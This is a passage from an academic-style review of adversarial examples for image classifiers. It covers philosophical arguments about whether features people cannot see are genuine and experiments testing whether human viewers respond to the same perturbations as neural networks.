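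For some classes, human judgement does determine the correct label. Whether a picture looks cheerful, for example, depends only on how it strikes people. But even for these classes, a pattern that nobody notices might reliably predict what viewers will say.

### Grue emeralds and natural similarity

A defender of human vision could drop the argument about labels and argue instead that people are better at telling which patterns will continue to hold. Buckner connects this with what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction.

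Goodman invented the colour word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours for emeralds after t.

"Grue" means green before a time t and blue after it, and "bleen" means the reverse. The mention of a time is not a good reason to reject "grue", because people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before t and bleen after t" and could object to it for the same reason. Goodman tried several ways to justify preferring "green" to "grue" and found that each failed. He concluded that we prefer "green" because our practices have long relied on it, which might be a historical accident.

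Like the emeralds examined so far in Goodman's riddle, a test set can fit two rules that give different answers on new cases. Two classifiers could agree on all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, even if one responded to fur and the other to a trace left by the camera. They would disagree once the cameras changed, and we could not have used their scores on the original pictures to decide which one to keep.

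A more powerful learning method cannot escape the riddle by relying on data alone, either. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, like any formal method of induction, needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. For an image classifier, those would include the list of classes, the design of the network and decisions about which pictures to collect. This argument counts against Ilyas and colleagues' phrase "the inherent geometry of the data" if the phrase suggests that the patterns do not depend on such choices.

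W. V. Quine answered Goodman in 1969 by appealing to evolution. In Buckner's account, people see green things, but not grue things, as alike because responding to green helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. We therefore have some reason to trust the similarities we notice without effort, although better evidence can override it.

Quine's argument for a human standard is better than the argument about labels because it explains why human judgments of similarity might track something outside us. The visual cues people use have had to work in many places, seasons and kinds of light. A pattern that a network found in one collection of photographs has been shown to work only on that collection and others like it.

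But the defence covers only the kinds of things our ancestors had to deal with. Buckner sees little reason to think that evolution prepared people for quantum physics or for predicting how proteins fold, and the same may be true of faint statistical regularities in digital pictures. Besides, a reason to start with the features humans use does not justify rejecting all others.

Quine expected mature sciences to gradually "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity" until the only features that mattered were those in the best-confirmed theories. Zoologists, for example, no longer class whales with fish, even though they look alike. Buckner infers that a follower of Quine should welcome features that people can't see if using them helps science predict and control more.

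The whale example also shows that Quine's standard is hard to meet. Zoologists reclassified whales as mammals because anatomy and ancestry fitted together in a theory that explained much else. High accuracy on a test set is much weaker evidence that a feature is genuine. Some philosophers also think that a successful explanation must give people a sense of understanding, which a feature nobody can grasp may never do.

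### Artefacts: patterns that are neither noise nor part of the object

Buckner thinks the patterns behind adversarial examples may be artefacts, like lens flare. He also compares them to the visual migraines he had while living in Germany, which occurred only when he cycled through a certain forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shape in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not part of the forest.

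The pitch of a passing train's horn is a more familiar case. The horn sounds the same note throughout. As the train approaches, it gives out each sound wave from a little nearer than the last, so the waves reach a listener closer together and the pitch sounds higher. If the horn's frequency is f, the speed of sound is c and the train's speed is v, a listener standing by the track hears

f · c / (c − v) as the train approaches, and f · c / (c + v) as it leaves.

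A train sounding a 400-hertz horn passes a listener at 30 metres per second. If sound travels at 343 metres per second, the listener hears about 438 hertz as the train approaches and about 368 as it moves away. Someone who didn't know about this Doppler shift would think the horn had changed its note, while someone who did could work out the train's speed from the two pitches. Forecasters use the same effect in radar to measure how fast rain is moving.

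Buckner takes another example, the Gibbs overshoot, from signal processing. Engineers often represent a signal as a sum of smooth waves, which works badly where the signal jumps. Take a signal that switches back and forth between −1 and 1. The matching sum is

(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18 a twentieth of a cycle after the jump, although the signal never goes above 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18, but it comes a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it.

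The overshoot reliably marks where the signal jumps but is misleading about its height. It may help someone time the beats in a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but it could badly mislead someone using the same recording to set the voltage of a pacemaker. Whether to keep an artefact therefore depends on the purpose and on knowing where the artefact came from.

Buckner thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that image classifiers produce useful artefacts of this kind. He points to image-generating networks, some of which left a faint checkerboard in their pictures. Researchers traced the checkerboard partly to the size of the steps in which the network built up the picture, and reduced it by using a different method. This shows that a network's arithmetic can leave regular traces in what it produces. It is weaker evidence about the patterns a classifier detects, because nobody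 has traced those to a design choice in the same way.

### Tests for telling artefacts from the rest

Buckner first asks researchers to sort non-robust features into kinds and find out what produces each kind. He starts with the two kinds Goh described, sums of many weak patterns and mixtures of a useful pattern with a useless one. He compares the mixtures to "grue" as artificial combinations, and would discard them because the useful pattern works better alone. He would keep the sums, which he describes as robust. But the sum Goh built from CIFAR-10 pictures was useful and non-robust, so the argument for keeping it has to be that it is useful.

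*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that may respond to patterns unrelated to the visible object from those that may respond to small, highly predictive parts of something people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The paper hypothesizes that many are of the second kind. If so, asking whether the network or the person has found the true feature would be misleading, because both respond to the whiskers, though the network does so at a finer grain.

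Gorton and Lewis's superposition theory would explain adversarial examples differently, because the overlaps that an attacker exploits come from how the network stores features, not from the animal in the image. Such an overlap is close to an artefact in Buckner's sense, even though each of the features involved may be genuine.

Another of Buckner's tests is whether different methods agree. Sociologists have no perfectly reliable way to measure most of what they study, so they apply several imperfect methods to the same question and trust an answer more when it recurs. Researchers could likewise train very different networks on the same pictures and see which features recur. But Buckner notes that they won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

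In 2023, Li and colleagues changed the training task and found that non-robust features did poorly outside ordinary labelling. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) interprets this result as a sign that consistent performance needs robust features, the ones that fit human intuition. But a feature can be useful for few tasks without being an artefact, just as a barcode is a real part of a biscuit packet even though it is useful for little except identifying the product.

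Agreement can also mislead. It is evidence that a pattern isn't an artifact of one kind of network, but the camera could still have produced it.

For that, it is better to ask, as Buckner suggests, whether changing the feature would change anything else. Medicine that stopped his migraines would not have altered the forest. By contrast, suppose a network predicts how a protein folds from an intricate pattern along its chain. If chemists could get the fold they wanted by altering that pattern, the pattern would be hard to dismiss. Buckner thinks demanding this of every science may be too strict.

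The test must be adapted for photographs, because editing a picture doesn't affect the cat itself. Besides swapping the cameras, a researcher could change the cat, for instance by clipping or dyeing its fur, and check whether the pattern changes in new photographs.

Buckner wants scientists to judge an explanation by how precise and accurate it is, how little it depends on background conditions, and how well it fits with other theories, as well as by how easily people grasp it. A feature that nobody can see might make up in precision what it loses in intelligibility. But non-robust features are fragile by definition, which counts against them when scientists consider dependence on background conditions.

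Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, explores what happens if such features pass every test except intelligibility. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him, and researchers often compare networks that rely on shortcuts to Hans. Boge considers the opposite case, a network that succeeds because parts of it do the work that concepts do in human reasoning, but for features that researchers don't understand. Scientists would be unable to explain such a network's correct answer even though it would not be relying on shortcuts. A human standard could still be useful for judging explanations, even if it did not determine which features exist.

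### When people can be wrong

A strict human standard also makes it hard to define errors. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that many people mistakenly define adversarial examples as inputs on which a machine departs from human judgement. Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because people can't depart from their own judgement. The definition would rule out similar weaknesses in human vision before anyone ran an experiment.

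The same goes for defining adversarial examples as changes that people can't perceive. If an alteration changes what a person sees in a picture, the person has perceived it, so the picture would no longer count as an adversarial example.

Elsayed and colleagues say that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, which is easy to identify on some tasks. For example, arithmetic determines whether a number is prime, whatever a person guesses in a hurry. Mistakes are harder to identify when the task is to label pictures. In their experiment, the researchers followed the usual rule that an altered picture keeps the original's label, and counted any other answer as wrong.

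The rule solves this problem because a person who sees the altered picture briefly can now disagree with the label that people gave the original. But it still uses human judgement to correct human judgement, so it could not reveal an error that everyone makes about the unaltered picture, however long they look. A defender of the human standard might reply that the right judge is an ideal viewer with plenty of time and a magnifying glass. Even that viewer could not recognize every useful pattern. According to Elsayed and colleagues, people find no meaningful structure in the pattern that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon, even when it is magnified enough to see.

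Henderson and colleagues try to detect errors without knowing the correct answer. They divide the change in a program's output by the change in its input and compare this ratio with those for ordinary data. A ratio far above normal suggests that something has gone wrong. For a program that summarises news, the average ratio was about 2.2 for ordinary texts and about 135 for attacked ones.

A change in a program's answer doesn't show which answer is right, and sometimes the new answer is correct. In one example, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a line praising an actor's film work, which changed the program's verdict from positive to negative. A human reader might have changed the verdict too.

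For photographs, what was in front of the camera is a firmer standard than either of these. The panda picture began as a photograph of a panda, so "gibbon" is the wrong answer to the question of which animal someone photographed, even if every viewer agreed with it. Buckner doubts that adversarial pictures usually have a true subject, since a program made them. That is plausible for pictures that a program generated from scratch, but not for altered photographs like the panda picture.

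Larger changes can make a picture stop looking like what was photographed. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked pictures that human raters thought no longer fitted their original labels. The raters have the best claim to be right about how such a picture looks, but they can be as wrong as the network about what stood in front of the camera.

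## Experiments on whether people respond to the same patterns as machines

Both sides of the argument over a human standard usually assume that people don't respond to the patterns behind adversarial examples. Anyone who looks at the altered panda will call it a panda, but a pattern could influence what people see and still be too weak to change the name they give. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups looked for such an influence by showing volunteers altered or computer-generated pictures.

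Most of these experiments used a forced choice, in which a volunteer must pick one of the answers on offer even if none seems right. Someone who guesses will pick the predicted answer half the time with two options and about 11% of the time with nine. A score reliably above chance shows that something in the picture influenced the answers, but not that the volunteers saw the object they named. If people have to call an orange-yellow blob either a bagel or a pinwheel, many may choose "bagel" for its colour without thinking they are looking at one.

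### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues designed an experiment to make any such influence as easy as possible to detect. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a brain, so they relied on changes designed for networks transferring to people. They altered each picture to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also placed a filter before each network to blur the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the alterations would not depend on detail people can't see.

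The pictures came from ImageNet and belonged to three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The changes moved colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice on the screen. This was four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw one picture at a time for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited further processing of the image. They then pressed one of two buttons, so chance accuracy was 50%.

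People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but any visible clutter might have that effect. The researchers therefore turned each alteration upside down and added it to the same picture. The flipped version changed the picture just as much, but it altered two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright version fooled them on 57% to 89%. Some people worked on more than one pair of classes, so there were 91 comparisons in all, and in 61 of them the person was less accurate with the upright alteration than with the flipped one.

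The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. The upright alteration raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because an alteration made for a particular cat picture may cover the cat's face, while the flipped version covers the carpet. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to view the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the flipped one. They accept that part of the original effect may come from hidden details.

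Elsayed and colleagues ran a better test, in which both available answers were wrong, so the alteration could not succeed by hiding the right one. For example, a person might see an airplane altered in 40 steps towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three image groups, and most often with spiders and snakes. The bias was significant in their faster answers but not in their slowest ones.

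So the alterations carried some information about the target class that people could use. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary viewing. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that people got only about 75% of the unaltered pictures right under these conditions, that the paired classes resemble each other, and that the pictures were large enough to extend into peripheral vision. They consider these sensible choices for detecting a small effect, but think many readers have wrongly taken the study as proof that adversarial examples for humans exist. Elsayed and colleagues chose changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give the original label.

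### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to avoid both brief glimpses and large alterations. A person with time to study a picture of an omelette will call it an omelette, whatever faint pattern someone has added. The researchers therefore showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which omelette looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same omelette, so people could not use it to choose between them.

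The pictures stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Colour values moved by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on the trial, and almost 400 people took part online in each of three experiments. Chance was 50% throughout, but the comparison differed:

- In one experiment, a photograph of a cat appeared in a version altered to look more like a cat to networks and a version altered to look less like one. The question is a natural one, but people might have chosen the more cat-like version only because the alteration had sharpened it.
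- In another, a photograph of something else appeared with an alteration towards "cat" and with the mirror image of that alteration. Both versions contained the same amount of change. The proper alteration distorted the picture more noticeably, although a control experiment suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.
- In the last, one version leaned towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The volunteers had to pick the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A general liking for the sharper or noisier picture could not explain why their choices changed with the question.

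In all three experiments, people chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than chance. The bias averaged between about 3 and 7 percentage points across the four sizes of change, and it grew with the size of the change. It was still detectable at 2 steps, where people in the last experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in making the pictures agreed on 85.3%.

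A simple model shows how large the gap is between people and the network. It assumes that on each trial the pattern either determines the answer or has no effect, in which case the answer is a random guess. Under this assumption, a score of 52% means that the pattern determined the answer on 4% of trials for people, while 85.3% means that it did so on about 71% for the network. The real process is surely more complicated.

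Volunteers could judge which picture of an omelette was "more like a cat" without seeing a cat in either. In a separate task, people who had to say what a single altered picture showed made few mistakes, even at 16 steps. The volunteers' preferences also matched the network's only weakly from one picture to the next, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The strange question is also a weakness of the design, because volunteers may have interpreted "more like a cat" in different ways.

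Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural pictures. They support this by comparing convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring areas much as the early visual system does, with self-attention networks, which compare patches from all over the picture. Alterations from either kind biased people, so the effect doesn't depend on a network's resemblance to the brain. When 396 people compared the two kinds of alteration directly, they chose the self-attention version as more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention alterations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the version whose alteration had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

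The role of edges allows a less surprising explanation of the 52%, which may reflect faint traces of robust features rather than human sensitivity to non-robust ones. People use edges to make out shapes, so an alteration that slightly strengthens a line where a cat's ear might be would favour "cat" through a feature people already use. Faint visible hints complicated the random-target relabelling experiment in the same way. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

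### Guessing what the machine would say

Other experiments used abstract patterns that didn't start from a recognisable photograph. Researchers had made these with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes a picture at random and keeps the changes that raise a network's confidence, until the network labelled the picture "baseball" or "bagel" with near certainty. The team that made some of the patterns called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that claim by telling people that a machine had given each picture a surprising label and asking them to guess the label.

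The researchers ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people, who could see each picture until they answered. Besides the abstract patterns, the researchers used pictures that look like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading surface textures. In one version, they left out the story about the machine and just asked, "What is this?"

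Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even these pictures.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalyzed the same data by calculating how often people agreed with the machine on average, which gives a very different impression from the earlier measure.

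| Pictures | Task | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Same 48 | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Same 48 | "What is this?", 48 labels | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| 8 static-like pictures | Pick the picture that fits a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |
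| 100 altered digits | Guess which other digit the machine read | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% |
| 22 photographs with an altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 87% | 73.5% |
| 106 textured objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 83% | 59.6% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the machine under that rule. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the machine on half of the pictures.

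The rule is a fair test of whether people do better than guessing, and they clearly do, since 10% is almost five times the chance level. But it can't show how much they agree. The average also hides large differences between pictures. One pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and people named it easily, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures in the guessing task.

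Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating implausible labels by colour or curvature. In their first new experiment, 200 people saw ten of the abstract patterns, each above four labels. Half of the participants saw three wrong labels drawn at random from the original list, and they chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared a visible trait with the pattern. For instance, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano appeared above "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time. The network had assigned its label more than 99% confidence with all of these alternatives available.

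That is strong evidence that the original scores depended on the wrong answers. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem and set the machine's first choice against its second, such as "bagel" against "pretzel". Agreement was still 61.6%. But a network that is almost certain of its first choice gives almost no weight to its second, so the second choice need not be the most tempting alternative for a person. Dujmović and colleagues, however, chose their competing labels by eye, looking for ones that would be hard to rule out. Their result shows that people can't single out the machine's label, but it doesn't show that the patterns contain nothing people can use.

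In the next experiment they kept the labels random and changed the pictures. First, 100 people picked the best and worst of five patterns that the network placed in the same class. Another 200 people then labelled either the best patterns or the worst, again with four options. Agreement with the network was well above the 25% expected by chance for the best patterns and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. So people can't simply have learned the same idea of a penguin as the network and recognised it in every pattern. Using only the best and worst patterns does exaggerate the difference.

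They then compared patterns made to fool networks trained on ImageNet with patterns made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. The 198 people whose answers they kept chose from ten labels, and agreed with the machine on about 26% of the ImageNet patterns but only at about chance on the digit patterns. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made static-like pictures with a standard attack, showed three at a time beside photographs of the target class, and asked which one contained the object. Agreement was at chance, and no single picture scored significantly above it. Zhou and Firestone had found 29% agreement, against 12.5% for guessing, with static-like pictures made another way. Those pictures often have a small blob near the middle, which might have helped people choose.

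Some adversarial pictures fool only one network, and people cannot reasonably be expected to label them as that network does. For their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 pictures for which any two of ten networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. People did better than chance when the wrong labels were random and slightly worse than chance when the labels competed. People therefore found patterns that work across many networks no easier to identify.

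Zhou and Firestone concede that their volunteers probably didn't truly recognise most of the pictures. They compare the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which nobody confuses with seeing a dog. They argue that a network can't make this distinction. It has to choose the best label from its list, as the volunteers did, and its high confidence may mean only that the other labels fit worse. This is a fair reason not to take "99% baseball" to mean that the network has recognised a baseball. But it also limits what their own results can show, because people and networks could agree on which label best fits a blob and still use quite different features to recognise real baseballs.

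They also doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that the limits of human eyesight could explain this, whatever features people use to recognise animals. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when an object changes colour or appears at an odd angle, which people can easily see. The limits of eyesight therefore can't explain every difference between people and networks, though they may explain the panda.

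### Turning bananas into a crocodile

Wichmann and Geirhos think that much of this work tests the wrong thing. An adversarial example for a network isn't just a picture that is hard to classify. The attacker can start from any picture the network gets right, choose any wrong class in advance, and reach it with a tiny change. They ask for the same from a human adversarial example. Let f(i) be the viewer's answer to picture i, and l its correct label. For an arbitrary picture with f(i) = l and an arbitrary other class t, there must be a change δ such that

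f(i + δ) = t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a small budget. Their illustration is a photograph of bananas. A standard ResNet-50 labels it a crocodile after a change of at most 1% of the range in each colour value, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. They conjecture that no change within that limit would make a person see a crocodile, although they say they would love to be proven wrong. A convincing demonstration would offer the choice between "banana" and "crocodile" and show the picture in the centre of vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

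This standard excludes several things that people have called human adversarial examples, such as photographs that everyone finds hard to classify, drawings that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck, and visual illusions that depend on particular arrangements of lines. None of these provides a way to make people see an arbitrary picture as belonging to an arbitrary class.

Wichmann and Geirhos base their conjecture on shape, because a tiny change can't move an object's outline. They cite experiments in which Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and almost always named the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture in 57% to 83% of cases. By 2021 some newer networks relied more on shape, but all 52 that the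 researchers compared still favoured texture more than people did.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, August 2023) came much closer to meeting the criterion than earlier studies. Elsayed and colleagues had guided their attack with a group of networks, mostly trained in the ordinary way, and a filter modelled on the eye. Gaziv and colleagues guided theirs with a single adversarially trained ResNet-50, and compared it with one without that training.

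The researchers recruited 119 people online. The pictures came from nine classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), and the program altered each one either to make the network give any wrong answer or to push it towards one of the other eight classes. Each picture appeared in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern, and the volunteer then chose among the nine classes, so chance was about 11%. The researchers used easy trials with a blue circle or triangle to adjust the scores for careless answers.

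At the largest size limit Gaziv and colleagues focused on, alterations made with the adversarially trained network stopped people from giving an image's original class in about 90% of cases. When the alterations were aimed at a chosen class, people reported that class 60% of the time. Alterations of the same size made with the ordinary network changed people's answers only weakly and never drew them towards the target class. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same limit, didn't work either. The researchers also estimate that people's answers withstand random changes of this size, so the direction of a change must matter as well as its size.

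The effect changed little across exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. It also held for a different set of starting images, found on the internet and social media, where the alterations produced the target answer 55% of the time.

The budget is where this falls short of the crocodile test. Gaziv and colleagues limit the total change, measured as in the relabelling experiment, to 30. Their pictures have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.01 in every value gives a total of only

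0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

Their budget of 30 is almost eight times as large. Spread evenly, it would move every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, whereas the common limit of 8 steps allows a total of only about 12. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so a change of 30 is far smaller than replacing the picture, though it is large compared with the attacks that fool ordinary networks.

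A change of that size may also alter what the picture shows. Raters thought some attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' hardened network had done this. If a program has drawn a faint beak and wing over a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the result.

The patterns that a network still uses after adversarial training strongly affect people. This supports the idea that robust features and human features overlap. The ordinary network's alterations have only a weak effect on people, which suggests that they mostly don't use the fragile patterns from the relabelling experiment.

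That weak effect is compatible with the results of Veerabadran and colleagues. They attacked several networks together, which favours patterns that networks share, and their side-by-side comparison could detect a shift of two percentage points. A test in which people choose among nine animals after a single glimpse would probably miss a shift that small.

### Pictures that match only for the machine

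The experiments described so far test whether changes that affect a network also affect people. But a network may ignore changes that people consider important. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in 2023 with what they call model metamers. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph, whatever it looks like to people.

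As Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, describe the procedure, a program records the network's activity A at one of its stages in response to, say, a photograph of a dog. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the noise step by step to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the activity that the adjusted picture produces. This is much the same calculation that Ilyas and colleagues used to filter pictures through a network. Once the activity matches at one stage, it matches at every later stage too, because each stage receives its input only from those before it. The network therefore gives the new picture the same label as the photograph.

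About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a picture for 300 milliseconds (according to the task diagram), then visual noise, and then chose one of 16 classes, so chance was about 6%. Metamers from the networks' early stages still resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. The pattern held for all ten networks in the first two experiments, including some trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, and for two networks that recognise spoken words.

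Labels didn't explain the results either, since networks trained without them gave similar results. Training networks to rely less on texture also didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly easier to recognise, while training with random changes of equal size did not, which fits the findings of Gaziv and colleagues. But people still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

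When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, those networks also often failed to recognise them, and their success predicted well how many people would recognise the same metamers. A picture that one network classifies as a dog may be unrecognisable noise to both people and a second network. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between pictures that it does not need to ignore to recognise objects, and that these differences vary between networks.

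The search that produces metamers starts from noise and can settle on any image, so it finds pictures that no camera would take. When the researchers pushed the search towards smoother pictures, people recognised the metamers of an ordinary network more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained one. A late metamer shows that a network can produce its answer without a visible dog, but not which features the network uses to classify an ordinary photograph of one. Researchers also can't run the test in the other direction, because they have no comparably complete record of activity in a human brain.

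### A difference of degree or of kind

If people and networks differed only in degree, the patterns that influence a network would shift people's answers in the same direction, but less. If they differed in kind, some patterns would strongly influence a network and not influence people at all, or the reverse.

Wichmann and Geirhos use a thought experiment to argue that people and networks differ deeply. Someone could use adversarial examples and unusual viewing angles to assemble a set of pictures that people label easily while networks score 0%, and then assemble another set of distorted pictures that networks label well and people label badly. They think this would be almost impossible if both recognised pictures in a similar way. But two viewers could use the same features and still fail on different pictures if they weighted those features differently. If both used outline and texture,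 but one relied mostly on outline and the other mostly on texture, a cat-shaped picture with elephant skin would mislead the viewer who relied on texture, and an elephant-textured picture with a distorted outline would mislead the viewer who relied on outline. The thought experiment therefore shows that the difference is large, but not that it is a difference in kind.

The evidence suggests that people and networks differ in degree, rather than in kind, in how they respond to small changes to photographs. In the side-by-side experiments, the alterations pushed people's responses in the direction the networks predicted, but much more weakly. The gap nearly closed when an adversarially trained network guided the alterations, and people then needed a change about twice as large as a second network of the same type did to show the same disruption.

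Some of the computer-generated pictures are harder to fit into that account. People did better than chance with Zhou and Firestone's static-like pictures, but not with those made by Dujmović and colleagues. People were also close to chance with the last-stage metamers of ordinary networks, which those networks classified as accurately as photographs. A null result can't rule out an effect as small as two percentage points, but these experiments give no evidence of one.

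A pattern that only one network responds to separates that network from other networks as well as from people. Nakkiran's adversarial examples are an extreme case. They fool their target and almost nothing else, so they are poor evidence of a special divide between human and machine vision. The pictures that fooled ten networks at once are better evidence, because people could not identify them when the other labels were plausible. However, those pictures were built to maximise a network's confidence, and the networks were trained on the same collection, so they may have learned the same quirks from it.

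People and networks probably share many features but weight them very differently, and networks probably also respond to some patterns that have no measurable effect on people. All of these studies used networks from 2023 or earlier. Newer networks may respond differently, as happened before when networks trained on larger datasets began to rely more on shape.

This makes it harder to use human vision as a standard. "No person sees it" may mean that nobody would report the pattern, or that it doesn't influence anybody's answers. The 2-step alterations shift people's choices by two percentage points, but the people whose choices they shift still see an omelette. Anyone who wants human vision to decide which features are genuine has to say whether such a shift is enough. If it is, patterns that people would dismiss as noise count as genuine. If people must recognise the feature, the answer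 can change with how long they have to look and which labels they can choose from, as it did for the volcano.

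## How human vision varies and where it stops

A person has to detect a pattern before they can recognise it or dismiss it as noise. Vision scientists have measured detection for decades, mostly with plain striped patches on a grey background. They have found that the limit of what people can detect varies widely with the viewer and the conditions.

### The faintest contrast a person can detect

The contrast of a striped patch is the difference between its brightest and darkest levels, divided by their sum. If the light stripes give off 101 units of light and the dark stripes 99, the contrast is 2/200, or 1%. Someone who can only just detect these stripes has a contrast sensitivity of 1/0.01, or 100.

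Sensitivity depends on how fine the stripes are, which researchers measure in cycles per degree. A cycle is one light stripe and the dark stripe beside it. A degree is the angle that a one-centimetre object takes up when it is 57 centimetres away. The contrast sensitivity function gives a person's sensitivity at each level of fineness. Some researchers call this function the "window of visibility", as in *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, because a person can see the patterns that fall inside it.

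Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured the coarser part of this function. They showed people a faint striped patch in one quarter of a screen, asked which quarter it was in, and adjusted the contrast to find the detection threshold. Except in very dim light, people were more sensitive to black-and-white stripes at 1 to 2 cycles per degree than to coarser or finer ones.

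In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest detail people can see by sliding a display on rails towards or away from 18 people. This let them vary the fineness of a pattern smoothly without resizing it digitally, which would have altered it. On average, people could detect black-and-white patterns up to 94 pixels per degree. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so this is 47 cycles per degree. Those with the sharpest sight reached 120 pixels per degree, or 60 cycles. The 20/20 line on an eye chart corresponds to only 30 cycles per degree.

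These limits apply to patterns with strong contrast, and fainter patterns have to be coarser to be visible. Suppose an attack turns a mid-grey area into stripes by raising some colour values by 8 steps out of 255 and lowering their neighbours by 8. On a typical screen, whose light output rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the stored value, the stripes would have a contrast of about 14%. Anyone with a sensitivity above about 7 for stripes that fine could detect them. Stripes made with changes of one step, roughly the size of the change to the panda, would have a contrast of about 1.7%, and a viewer would need a sensitivity of about 58 to detect them. Real perturbations are irregular, and the detail in a photograph hides them better than plain grey does, so they are easiest to see in smooth areas such as sky.

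### How the limit moves

Wuerger and colleagues varied the background's brightness from 0.02 to 7,000 candelas per square metre. Sensitivity to black-and-white stripes rose until the background reached 200, about as bright as an ordinary monitor, and then fell sharply. Sensitivity to coloured stripes did not drop significantly at the bright end.

Sharpness also drops quickly with distance from the centre of vision. Ashraf and colleagues measured this drop separately for patterns that varied in brightness and patterns that varied in colour. The figures for 10 degrees from the centre are calculated from the declines they report.

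| Pattern | Finest detail at the centre of vision | Finest detail 10 degrees away |
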